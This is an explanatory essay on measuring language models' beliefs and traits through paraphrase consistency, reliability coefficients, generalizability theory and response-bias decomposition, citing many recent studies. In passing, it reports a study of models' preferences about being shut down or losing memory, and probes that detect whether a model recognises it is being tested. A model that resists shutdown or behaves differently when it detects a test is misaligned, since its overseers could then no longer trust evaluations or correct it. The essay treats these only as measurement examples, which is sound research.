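variance of X = variance of T + variance of E

Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. It is 1 if all the differences between propositions would recur and 0 if none would.

The share of agreeing pairs can be converted into this measure. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, worked out how for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a model gets a fraction θ of a question's wordings right. Two wordings picked at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². These add up to 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), and θ(1 − θ) is the variance of the scores within that paraphrase set. Averaging over all questions gives

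consistency = 1 − 2 × average variance within a paraphrase set

The share of variance that comes from wording is the average variance within sets divided by the total variance. The total is A(1 − A), where A is the model's overall accuracy, so the same consistency can correspond to very different shares. At 90.5% consistency, wording accounts for 19% of the variance if the model is right half the time and 30% if it is right 80% of the time. If accuracy is 95%, wording accounts for all of the variance, because the model gets 95% of the wordings of every question right.

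The reliability of a single wording is one minus this share, or 0.70 in the example with 80% accuracy. The kappa statistic, which corrects agreement for chance, gives the same number if chance agreement is calculated from accuracy. Chance agreement here is 68%, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.70.

Srikanth and colleagues applied their measure to 1,000 reasoning problems, for which people wrote 7,782 paraphrases. The most accurate model they tested, a version of RoBERTa, had a consistency of around 0.9. On three of the four datasets, it was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, probably because people changed the sentences more. RoBERTa is an old model, but many newer studies rely on machine-written paraphrases, so their consistency figures could be higher than human paraphrases would produce.

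### Why more wordings raise reliability

Averaging several answers cancels some of the error. How much it cancels depends on how alike the wordings are, and psychologists distinguish three cases:

- Parallel wordings have the same true score for every proposition and the same error variance.
- Tau-equivalent wordings have the same true scores, but some produce more erratic answers than others. ("Tau" is the Greek letter for the true score.)
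- Congeneric wordings measure the same thing on different scales. A change in the model's belief might move its answers to one wording a lot and its answers to another only slightly.

Parallel wordings are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a researcher adds up the answers to k of them, and the errors are uncorrelated. The true scores are identical, so their sum is kT, with a variance of k² × variance of T. The errors partly cancel, so their sum has a variance of only k × variance of E. The reliability of the total is therefore

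k² × variance of T / (k² × variance of T + k × variance of E)

Let r be the reliability of one wording, which is also the correlation between any two parallel wordings. Dividing the top and bottom by k × variance of X gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of k wordings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation is 0.5, eight wordings have a reliability of 4 / 4.5, or 0.89. Two would have 0.67 and twenty 0.95.

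Researchers more often report Cronbach's alpha, which they can calculate from a single round of answers:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the wordings' variances / variance of the total)

With eight wordings that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, the total has a variance of 8 + 56 × 0.5 = 36. Alpha is then 8/7 × (1 − 8/36), which is 0.89 again. For yes/no answers, alpha has an older name, KR-20, after Kuder and Richardson. Each wording's variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the share of propositions that get a "Yes". *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out that, for a fixed number of items, alpha depends only on their average correlation. If errors are uncorrelated, alpha equals the reliability of tau-equivalent wordings and underestimates the reliability of congeneric ones.

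A more direct method is to write two versions of a whole questionnaire and correlate the results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) did this with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a political quiz. Models' average responses to the official and paraphrased statements correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French, though the correlation for individual models was as low as 0.79. These correlations estimate the reliability of one version, but they don't rule out a shift that affects all the statements together. With the paraphrased statements, GPT-3.5's position on the economic scale still differed by about 2.6 points between languages, which is a problem of measurement invariance.

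Lin explains that a score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.63, even with something it measures perfectly apart from random error. High reliability does not guarantee a strong correlation, because even a perfectly reliable score may measure the wrong thing.

### Errors that the wordings share

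Spearman–Brown and alpha both assume uncorrelated errors. Rewordings can easily violate this assumption, because whatever they have in common pushes the answers in the same direction. Suppose a model tends to say "Yes" when the first mountain is the more famous one, and that fame is unrelated to what the model believes about height. Belief accounts for 20% of the variance in its single answers, fame for 30%, and random error for the rest. Any two wordings then correlate at 0.5, and the alpha of eight is 0.89, as before. But belief accounts for only 36% of the variance in the total, and fame for 53%. Adding more wordings of the same kind raises both shares slightly by reducing random error, but belief's share can never exceed 40%.

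A uniform tendency to say "Yes" doesn't inflate alpha when a study compares propositions, because it raises every proposition's score by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. (If a model says "Yes" to everything, alpha is undefined, as is kappa.) The tendency does inflate alpha when a study compares models or simulated people, since some say "Yes" more readily than others. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that models' apparent consistency on questionnaires fell steeply as the design did more to separate response bias from the trait being measured.

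The psychologist Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specific" for a scale made reliable by asking nearly the same thing repeatedly. Suppose eight items on a sociability scale all ask, in slightly different words, whether someone likes parties. The answers will agree closely and alpha will be high, but the scale will measure fondness for parties rather than sociability. Boyle (1991), in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, argued that "internal consistency" is a misnomer because a high value may only mean that one item has been rephrased several times.

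A paraphrase set is supposed to repeat the same content, so the repetition isn't a fault. But alpha cannot separate the shared proposition from the surface features that the wordings also share.

A high alpha also doesn't guarantee that the wordings measure a single thing. Huysamen showed this with simple numerical examples, and the same can happen with rewordings. Suppose four wordings are yes/no questions that correlate at 0.7 with one another, four are multiple-choice questions that also correlate at 0.7, and answers in one format are uncorrelated with answers in the other. The average correlation across all eight wordings is only 0.3, but alpha is still fairly high at 0.77.

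*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models often have an alpha above 0.8 on multiple-choice personality tests, yet their scores change when researchers administer an equivalent version. All the items in a test share an answer format and instructions, which may help to explain this pattern. Alpha counts any effect of these shared features as reliability, and the effect becomes visible only when the format changes.

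### Sampling families of wordings

Cortina (1993) concluded that the right estimate of reliability depends on which sources of variance a researcher cares about. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, makes that choice explicit. Researchers treat each condition of measurement as a facet, vary several facets in one experiment, and estimate how much variance each contributes. They can then predict how reliable a different design would be.

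For a belief, the most useful facet is the family of wordings. A family is a group of wordings that share a feature, such as yes/no questions, choices between two mountains, or statements to mark true or false. Suppose a researcher puts many propositions to a model in several families and finds these variances:

- Propositions, 0.3. Some propositions get more acceptance than others in every family.
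- Proposition by family, 0.4. The model might accept that the Weisshorn is higher in yes/no questions and reject it in multiple choice, and do the reverse for another pair of mountains.
- Residual, 0.3. This includes differences between wordings in the same family and random sampling.

A researcher who uses ten wordings from one family cannot separate the 0.3 for propositions from the 0.4 for the interaction, because both recur in every answer. Reliability therefore appears to be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3/10), or 0.96. To find out how well the scores would hold up in other families, the interaction has to count as error:

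coefficient = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4/number of families + 0.3/number of wordings)

| Design | Coefficient across families |
|---|---|
| 10 wordings from one family | 0.41 |
| 1,000 wordings from one family | 0.43 |
| 2 wordings from each of five families | 0.73 |
| 1 wording from each of ten families | 0.81 |

Spreading the same ten questions over ten families nearly doubles the coefficient, but asking a hundred times as many questions in one family barely changes it.

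This coefficient concerns the order of the propositions, so it ignores anything that moves them all equally. If some families produce more "Yes" answers than others across all propositions, the order stays the same, but the answer about any one mountain may change. The absolute coefficient is stricter and counts these differences between families as error. If they have a variance of 0.1 in the example, the absolute coefficient for the design with five families is 0.70, instead of 0.73.

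### How much the wording matters in practice

Some real results are more extreme than the constructed example. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) tested eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Each model answered questions in five formats, including forced choices, exchange rates between outcomes, and predictions of its own choices. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covered five. The interaction of model, format and outcome accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, and only 12.4% was common to all the formats. In simulated data with no effect of format, the interaction's share rarely exceeded 36.5%. With all five formats combined, the coefficient was 0.348. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that reaching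 0.80 would take 38 formats.

Hung's formats differ far more than ordinary rewordings do, and a model could reasonably treat an exchange rate and a forced choice as different questions. But smaller changes can matter too. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes that read a model's internal activations to detect whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe by comparing activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on prompts that don't. Noël crossed six ways of announcing a test with six ordinary framings and kept the task identical. Across four sizes of one model, differences between the sizes accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The coefficient was 0.018 with one pair of framings. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Four models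 are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between those two improvements is large.

Noël's design also shows how researchers can overcount their wordings. It crosses six framings with six others, and the 36 resulting prompts are not independent because they share framings. Treating them as independent gave a coefficient of 0.629 for the whole design, compared with 0.257 from the correct analysis. The same error could affect a paraphrase set made by combining a few openings with a few endings.

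Other studies have found that wording has little effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 2.7% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to the prompt. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. In a safety benchmark graded by three models, wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, the choice of grader for 43.8%, and the interaction between wording and grader for 12.4%.

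These figures conflict with Hung's and Noël's less than they appear to. Messing kept the answer format the same in every version, so most of the differences between families did not arise. Messing was also estimating the error in an average over many questions. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in such an average, as they did for Faghih and colleagues, but a claim about belief concerns the individual answers.

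To find the interaction, researchers need families that differ in the features that affect the answers. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 small open models on a personality questionnaire, using five equivalent versions of each part. In most of the models, changing the task instruction or the symbols that label the options affected the answers more than rewording the item did. Most paraphrase sets reword only the item.

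Averaging over a facet reduces only the errors that differ along it. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate mathematics lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and most of the rest was common to the models. Keeping only the unanimous ratings made the match with learning worse. Similarly, averaging over wordings would not remove a bias that appears in every family of wordings.

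### Local independence and uneven precision

Item response theory describes each answer separately instead of starting from a total. In a common version, every proposition has a level θ, which for this purpose is how strongly the model leans towards accepting it. The probability of a "Yes" is given by

log-odds of "Yes" = a × (θ − b)

where b is the level at which a wording gets "Yes" half the time, and a is how sharply the answers respond to θ. Smolin and Wilder's equation for decisions had a similar form.

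To combine the answers, researchers assume local independence, which means that once θ is fixed, knowing one answer does not help predict another. Exam designers have long known that groups of related questions, such as five about the same reading passage, violate this assumption. A student who misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong, so the exam contains less information than its length suggests. A common remedy is to treat such a group, called a testlet, as a single unit. Rewordings of one question also form a testlet, because an odd association with the name "Weisshorn" could affect every answer.

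Ignoring this can make the estimate of θ look more precise than it is. Each wording contributes information equal to a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a "Yes", and the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose a is 1.5 for all eight wordings and the model is equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No" to each. The standard error is 0.47 if the answers are locally independent, but 1.33 if they are really one answer repeated eight times. In a real set of eight wordings, the effective number of answers will usually be between one and eight.

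Precision also varies with the level of θ, whereas a reliability coefficient gives one figure for the whole scale. If θ is two units above b, the probability of a "Yes" is 95%, and the standard error is 1.11 even with eight independent answers. Eight out of eight is the most likely result at that level and would be even more likely at any higher one, so unanimity shows that a model leans towards "Yes" but reveals little about how strongly.

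Alpha can be high even when a model fails to reproduce one end of a scale. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers to questionnaires about computers and mobile devices with answers from a model role-playing various people. Alpha was about 0.94 for the model, within 0.02 of the human figure, yet almost none of the model's answers fell at the lower end of the scale. Among real people who had not used the internet in the past month, 69% chose the lowest option for every computer item, but none of the 25 simulated people with the same background did.

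### From a collection of propositions to a single one

Reliability is a ratio, so it depends on how much the propositions differ as well as on the size of the errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked short answers to science questions against ten-point checklists. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known. The model got 4.72% of its marks wrong on the 180 answers it marked in full. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so an error-free marker would have appeared no more reliable.

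Zhu then simulated a marker with the same error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all the answers were equally good on average to 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. A marker with a 10% error rate and another with a 20% error rate could both score about 0.45 if the second marked answers that varied more in quality. Claude's mistakes were concentrated in particular questions and answers, which raised KR-20 to 0.522 from the 0.470 it would have averaged if they had been independent.

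A paraphrase study works the same way. Suppose a researcher scores each proposition by the model's average probability of "Yes", and a fresh selection of wordings would typically change that score by 0.1. If the collection mixes obvious truths with obvious falsehoods, the true scores might have a standard deviation of 0.4, and reliability is 0.16 / 0.17, or 0.94. If it contains only close calls, with a standard deviation of 0.1, reliability is 0.50. The error is the same in both collections, so the higher reliability doesn't make any individual score more precise. If the Weisshorn question scores 0.65, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.85 in either collection, so even the model's lean towards "Yes" is in doubt.

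A claim about one proposition therefore needs an estimate of the error in that proposition's score, and the simplest way to get one is to compare families. Suppose a researcher asks about the Weisshorn with two wordings in each of five families, and the shares of "Yes" are 100%, 100%, 50%, 100% and 0%. The average is 70%, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the five shares divided by the square root of five, which is 20 points. With so few families, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 100%. The original eight wordings, all answered "Yes", would give a standard error of zero, but only because they come from one family and so cannot show any difference between families.

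Messing uses a more general formula for averages over many questions, which divides each source of variance by the number of questions, wordings, graders or repeats that the design averages over. Leaving out the effects of prompts and graders made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in the studies of safety and political ideology. Because those effects don't shrink as the number of questions grows, a larger benchmark makes the false precision worse.

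However, a few wordings give only a rough estimate of the error. Zhu simulated a marker that always gave the same mark under the same wording but changed its marks when the wording changed. Repeating one wording would give a perfect reliability of 1. With three wordings, the average reliability estimate was 0.865, which was close to the true value, but estimates from individual simulated studies mostly fell between 0.667 and 0.988.

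Researchers can discard unstable propositions instead of estimating the error for each one. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* with 239 political statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They asked models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer for or against each statement, and sampled 30 answers per prompt. They kept a statement only if the samples clearly favoured one side, the verdict stayed the same across three paraphrases and when the two answer options were swapped, and the verdict reversed when the statement was negated or replaced by its opposite. They then inferred a political stance from the statements that passed every test.

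On those statements, the larger models agreed most often with left-wing parties. They favoured a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but they also supported law and order and had no clear position on migration. Ceron and colleagues concluded that earlier claims of a left-wing leaning held reliably only for models with at least 20 billion parameters. Screening limits the result to the statements that pass, and these may be the ones on which a model's training was most one-sided.

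The paraphrase test was by far the easiest to pass. Six students responded to 50 of the statements to provide a human comparison. The largest Llama 2 model had a kappa of 0.89 between original statements and paraphrases, almost the same as the students' 0.90. A consistent respondent would have a kappa of −1 between original statements and their negations, but the students reached −0.69 and the model only −0.36. The two smallest models did no better than random answering on negations and opposites, although their kappas for paraphrases were 0.52 and 0.60.

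## How a shared surface bias produces agreement

Ceron and colleagues found that the models they tested did much better on paraphrases than on negations. A preference for one answer, whatever the question, could explain this gap, because it only becomes visible when the question is reversed.

Psychologists write questionnaires to account for people who tend to agree with statements regardless of content. A neuroticism scale contains forward items, such as "I worry about things", and reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

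### Separating a trait from a bias

Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff express this idea as an equation in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. On a scale with midpoint m, a respondent's answer to an item is

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here k is the keying, which is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The bias is a response bias, the kind of shared surface bias that favours one end of a scale or one labelled option. It moves every answer by the same amount in the same direction. The noise averages out over many items, so the respondent's average answers are

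forward average = trait + bias

reversed average = 2m − trait + bias

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = m + (forward average − reversed average) / 2

bias = (forward average + reversed average) / 2 − m

Suppose a respondent averages 4.4 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reversed items of a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3. Half the difference between the two averages is 0.3, so the trait is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. Their mean is 4.1, so the bias is 4.1 − 3 = 1.1. This respondent is only slightly above the midpoint in neuroticism but tends to agree with items regardless of their content. The trait score would have been 4.4 on a questionnaire with only forward items, and 2.2 on one with only reversed items, scored backwards.

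The same two averages reveal whether a group of respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. The bias enters both averages with a plus sign, while the trait enters one with a plus and the other with a minus. Across respondents, therefore,

covariance of the two averages = variance of bias − variance of trait

The correlation between people's forward and reversed averages is negative if they differ mainly in how neurotic they are, and positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree. When trait and bias are unrelated and noise is negligible, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents, where ρ is the correlation.

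### Personality and risk questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 chat models, asking each item in a fresh conversation at temperature 0. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. The researchers compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same items. The ranges in the table cover the five personality traits that the questionnaire measures.

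| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reversed averages | −0.82 to −0.69 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Share of variance between respondents due to bias | 9% to 16% | 81% to 90% |

Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74. Some models favoured the top of the scale and others the bottom, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones. Their typical bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

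The researchers then added 24 instruments that measure willingness to take risks, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In some of the resulting 29 instruments every item pointed the same way, while in others about half were reversed. The correlation between the share of reversed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally consider good. On instruments with about half their items reversed, the average correlation was close to zero.

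The equation explains why. Before calculating consistency, researchers score reversed items backwards, which flips the sign of the bias in those items. Two forward items then share both the trait and the bias. A forward and a reversed item share the trait, but the bias pushes their scores apart. In a long questionnaire where a fraction p of the items are reversed,

average covariance between items = variance of trait + (1 − 2p)² × variance of bias

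If the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in single answers, bias for 50% and noise for 40%, the average correlation between answers is 0.60 with no reversed items, 0.23 with a quarter reversed and 0.10 with half reversed. A paraphrase set has no reversed items, so it is the least useful of these designs for distinguishing bias from belief.

Models sometimes misread negation, and a model that missed the "not" in a reversed item would appear to have a response bias. To check this, the researchers recalculated the personality correlations using only the reversed items without negation. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. The link between reversed items and consistency also held when the researchers showed the model its earlier items, used its answer probabilities instead of its text, or flipped the order of the answer scale.

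The study compares models with one another, which limits what it implies about beliefs. The 81% to 90% that bias accounts for is a share of the differences between models, not of any one model's answers. If training had made all 56 models equally agreeable, bias would account for all the remaining differences in their agreeableness scores, however small the bias was. This is less of a worry because most of the estimates for individual models were near the midpoint on every trait.

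The equation also counts social desirability as part of the trait. A model trained to sound pleasant might agree that it stays calm and deny that it worries, because those are the more attractive answers. Its answers would reverse when the item was reversed, so it would be scored as low in neuroticism and as having no bias.

Finally, the study covers only personality and risk. Some of its items, such as "I like to go to parties", describe things a language model can't do. When a model has no facts about itself to draw on, little except its biases can determine its answer. Models do learn facts about mountains from training data, so bias probably affects those answers less, especially when the fact is well known.

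### Leaning towards "Yes" or "No"

The same formulas apply to yes/no questions, with "Yes" scored as 1, "No" as 0 and a midpoint of 0.5. The complement, which is true exactly when the original proposition is false, replaces the reversed items. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to all eight wordings about the Weisshorn, then "Yes" to six of eight wordings of "Is the Matterhorn at least as high as the Weisshorn?" The averages are 1 and 0.75, so the estimate for belief is 0.625, only slightly above the midpoint, and the bias is 0.375. Most of the agreement in the first set therefore came from a bias towards "Yes". These estimates are rough near the ends of the scale. A model that answers "Yes" every time can't do so more often, so the formulas can understate both the belief and the bias.

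The direction of models' bias is less clear. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Five models classified passages from legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version, they chose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". In other versions, they answered "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, every model answered "No" to the plain yes/no question more often than it had chosen the second label in the neutral version, by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that in English the models are biased towards the word "No", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

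Braun's counts don't support that conclusion. A model that answers "No" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is accepting that the clause is valid, so its answers should be compared with how often it chose the first label. Braun compared them with the second. Measured against the first label, all five models said "No" less often than expected. The bias formula gives a similar result when applied to the 3,394 English questions:

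| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Bias towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +13 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +10 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 point |

Without a bias, the two percentages in each row would add up to 100. Four of the models leaned towards "Yes", and GPT-4o hardly leaned either way. By the same calculation, all five leaned towards "Yes" in Polish, but they showed no common direction in German. The extra "No" answers to the plain question may instead be due to a preference for the first option. The neutral version always named the same label first, so this preference could have inflated that label's count and made the yes/no version look negative by comparison.

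Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that wordings that ask for agreement make many models more likely to say "Yes", and that some of this tendency is present before a model is trained to be an assistant. Replacing a word with its antonym also caused many inconsistencies, as one would expect if models keep leaning towards one answer when the correct answer changes.

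Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, got a more mixed result from 106 models. Parikh asked the models about both options in 20 everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. On average, the models answered "Yes" to 48% of neutral questions ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% of confident ones ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and 68% of tentative ones ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?").

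The effect of "right?" has changed over time. It raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 7 in Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, so the newer models haven't simply become resistant to pressure.

The wording of the neutral question also affects the result. When it was "Should I go with Luna?", models said "Yes" 71% of the time, and "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points. When the question named both cats, they said "Yes" 31% of the time, and "right?" made almost no difference on average. Takayama and colleagues and Parikh could therefore both be right about the models and wordings they tested. For the same reason, researchers can't measure a model's lean towards "Yes" once and subtract it from every later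 result.

Asking about both cats cancels a constant preference for "Yes" or "No", but not one that appears only when the question ends in "right?". To check for this, Parikh had the models answer with the letters A and B, and alternated which letter meant "yes". In the models that had agreed more when asked "right?", most of the extra agreement disappeared. It fell from 24 points to 6 in Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 16 to zero in Qwen 2.5 72B. The extra agreement had largely been a habit of writing "yes". Of the 49 models that had clearly resisted "right?", 48 still did when answering with letters.

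The cat questions also show how a badly chosen opposite can make a model look biased when it isn't. "Willow is the better choice" is not the complement of "Luna is the better choice", because the two names might be equally good. A model that rates the names equally should answer "No" to both, and the bias formula would count this as a strong lean towards "No". Similarly, a model could reasonably answer "Yes" to both "Should I go with Luna?" and "Should I go with Willow?" The complement about the mountains avoids this problem because "at least as high as" covers a tie.

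### Position and labels

One of the eight wordings about the Weisshorn ends with "yes or no?" A model that answers "Yes" might be accepting the proposition, favouring the word "yes" or picking the first option. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities, building on earlier evidence that models too often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it. Across 20 moral dilemmas, ten leading models and 1.35 million trials, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the response.

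A researcher can separate the three influences by varying them independently. Half the questions would ask about the proposition and half about its complement. Within each half, "yes" would come first in half the questions and "no" in the others. Some versions would use words as answers and others would use letters, alternating which letter means "yes". Comparing the averages then gives the effect of each feature while the others balance out.

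*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes position bias, a preference for options in a particular place, from selection bias, a preference for particular labels. Labels can matter even when the order stays the same. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier studies' conclusions about models' moral views don't hold up, because the way those studies presented the options influenced the answers.

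Position bias can produce perfect agreement on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and picks the second option on all the others. If a researcher rewords the questions but keeps the options in the same order, the model gives the same answer to every wording of every question. It is right about 55% of the time, because the second option is correct on a quarter of the questions it doesn't know. If the researcher instead asks each question four times, moving the options so that each answer appears once in each position, the model gives the same answer all four times only on the 40% of questions it knows.

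Position bias could therefore account for some of the agreement that Lunardi and colleagues measured, since they never moved the options.

The lottery tasks that Meyer and colleagues used raise the same issue. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model biased toward the letter B will appear to prefer risk. If the risky lottery is B in one problem and A in the next, only a model that prefers risk will switch letters. The researchers also suggest flipping the answer scale on half the items, an easy way to balance a questionnaire without rewriting it. They haven't tested this. In their experiments, they flipped the scale on every item or on none. Flipping every item just makes a bias toward the first option push all the answers in the opposite direction.

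### Cues in the subject's name

A cue in the name of a question's subject remains when the order or labels of the options change. It usually remains when the question is reworded too, because the new wording has to identify the same subject and usually uses the same name. For example, a model can correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned about Lindgren or because her name sounds Swedish.

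Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated these cases in GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2. They used name generators to invent people, towns, companies and bands, removed any that exactly matched a real name in the database Wikidata, and inserted the rest into the ParaRel templates. The models couldn't have memorized anything about these subjects. The researchers treated an answer as confident if it was among the model's three most probable answers for at least five wordings. They then looked for three cues that might have produced it:

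- Name bias. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence of the form "[name] is a common name in the following country:". If the answer to the original question was among the ten most probable completions, the name could have suggested it.
- Prompt bias. They replaced the name with "He", "She" or another general word. If the same answer still ranked in the top ten, the rest of the sentence could have suggested it.
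- Overlapping words. The answer repeated part of the subject's name, as when a model completes "San Salcos, the capital of" with "Sal".

For GPT-2 XL, the researchers collected 1,868 invented facts on which the model gave the same answer across wordings and a single one of these cues could explain that answer. They found only 191 real facts that met their strict conditions for genuine recall. These figures don't measure how common each process is, because the researchers chose the questions and filtered the two sets differently, but they do show that a model can answer consistently about people who don't exist.

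The filters also missed some cues. GPT-2 XL connected the invented names "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

One of their examples, Kye Ji-Su, shows how a guess of this kind gets through both a paraphrase test and a balanced set. Suppose nobody of that name appears in a model's training data, and the model has learned that the name sounds Korean. It might complete the ParaRel templates for citizenship like this:

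1. Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of **South Korea**.
2. Kye Ji-Su holds a citizenship of **South Korea**.
3. Kye Ji-Su has a citizenship of **South Korea**.
4. Kye Ji-Su, a citizen of **South Korea**.
5. Kye Ji-Su, who is a citizen of **South Korea**.

The model would answer "Yes" if the first sentence were turned into a yes/no question, and "No" if asked whether Kye Ji-Su lacks South Korean citizenship. The trait-and-bias formulas would then give the maximum score for belief and zero for bias. Reversing the question doesn't expose the cue, because the cue favours one proposition over its negation, just as a belief does.

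The model's answer may be more than a surface reaction. A person who knew only the name might also guess South Korea, and the model may have a sound general belief about which names are common there, even though it has no information about Kye Ji-Su. One useful test is to tell the model that Kye Ji-Su is a Canadian citizen who gave up South Korean citizenship years ago. A model that was reasoning from the name should change its answer. One that still answered "South Korea" would be following the name regardless of the evidence.

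For real people, a researcher can also replace the name with a description. A model that knows where Astrid Lindgren was born should give the same answer when asked where the creator of Pippi Longstocking was born. The description has associations of its own. The model also might not know who wrote the book, so success would be more informative than failure.

Guesses from names aren't limited to old models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied them first in a controlled setting. They invented 20,000 people, gave each a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers then tested methods for distinguishing the models' answers about people in the training data from answers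 they made up about people who weren't. Some methods worked well when ρ was zero, but most did badly when it was 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than ones a tenth of that size.

The team then asked GPT-5 and three other models real factual questions, ten times each. The models gave the same answer more often when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. That alone doesn't prove they were following a misleading association, since names also appear together when they are really connected. The results for the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, are stronger evidence. On the questions with the closest associations, most detection methods were barely better than chance at identifying these models' wrong answers.

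In one case, a model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the researchers' measure, "computer scientist" was about eight times as closely associated with the wrong answer as with the right one. Any paraphrase that kept "computer scientist" would keep that cue. Omitting the phrase would weaken the bias toward the wrong answer, but Adve's name was also more closely associated with the wrong society.

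### What a balanced set can expose

In a balanced set, belief and response bias predict opposite answers on about half the items. Such a set can expose any bias that stays the same when the question is reversed, such as a constant preference for "Yes", for the letter B or for the high end of a scale. Each bias has to be balanced separately. Adding complements doesn't expose a preference for the first of four options. Rotating the options can, but it doesn't expose a preference for "Yes".

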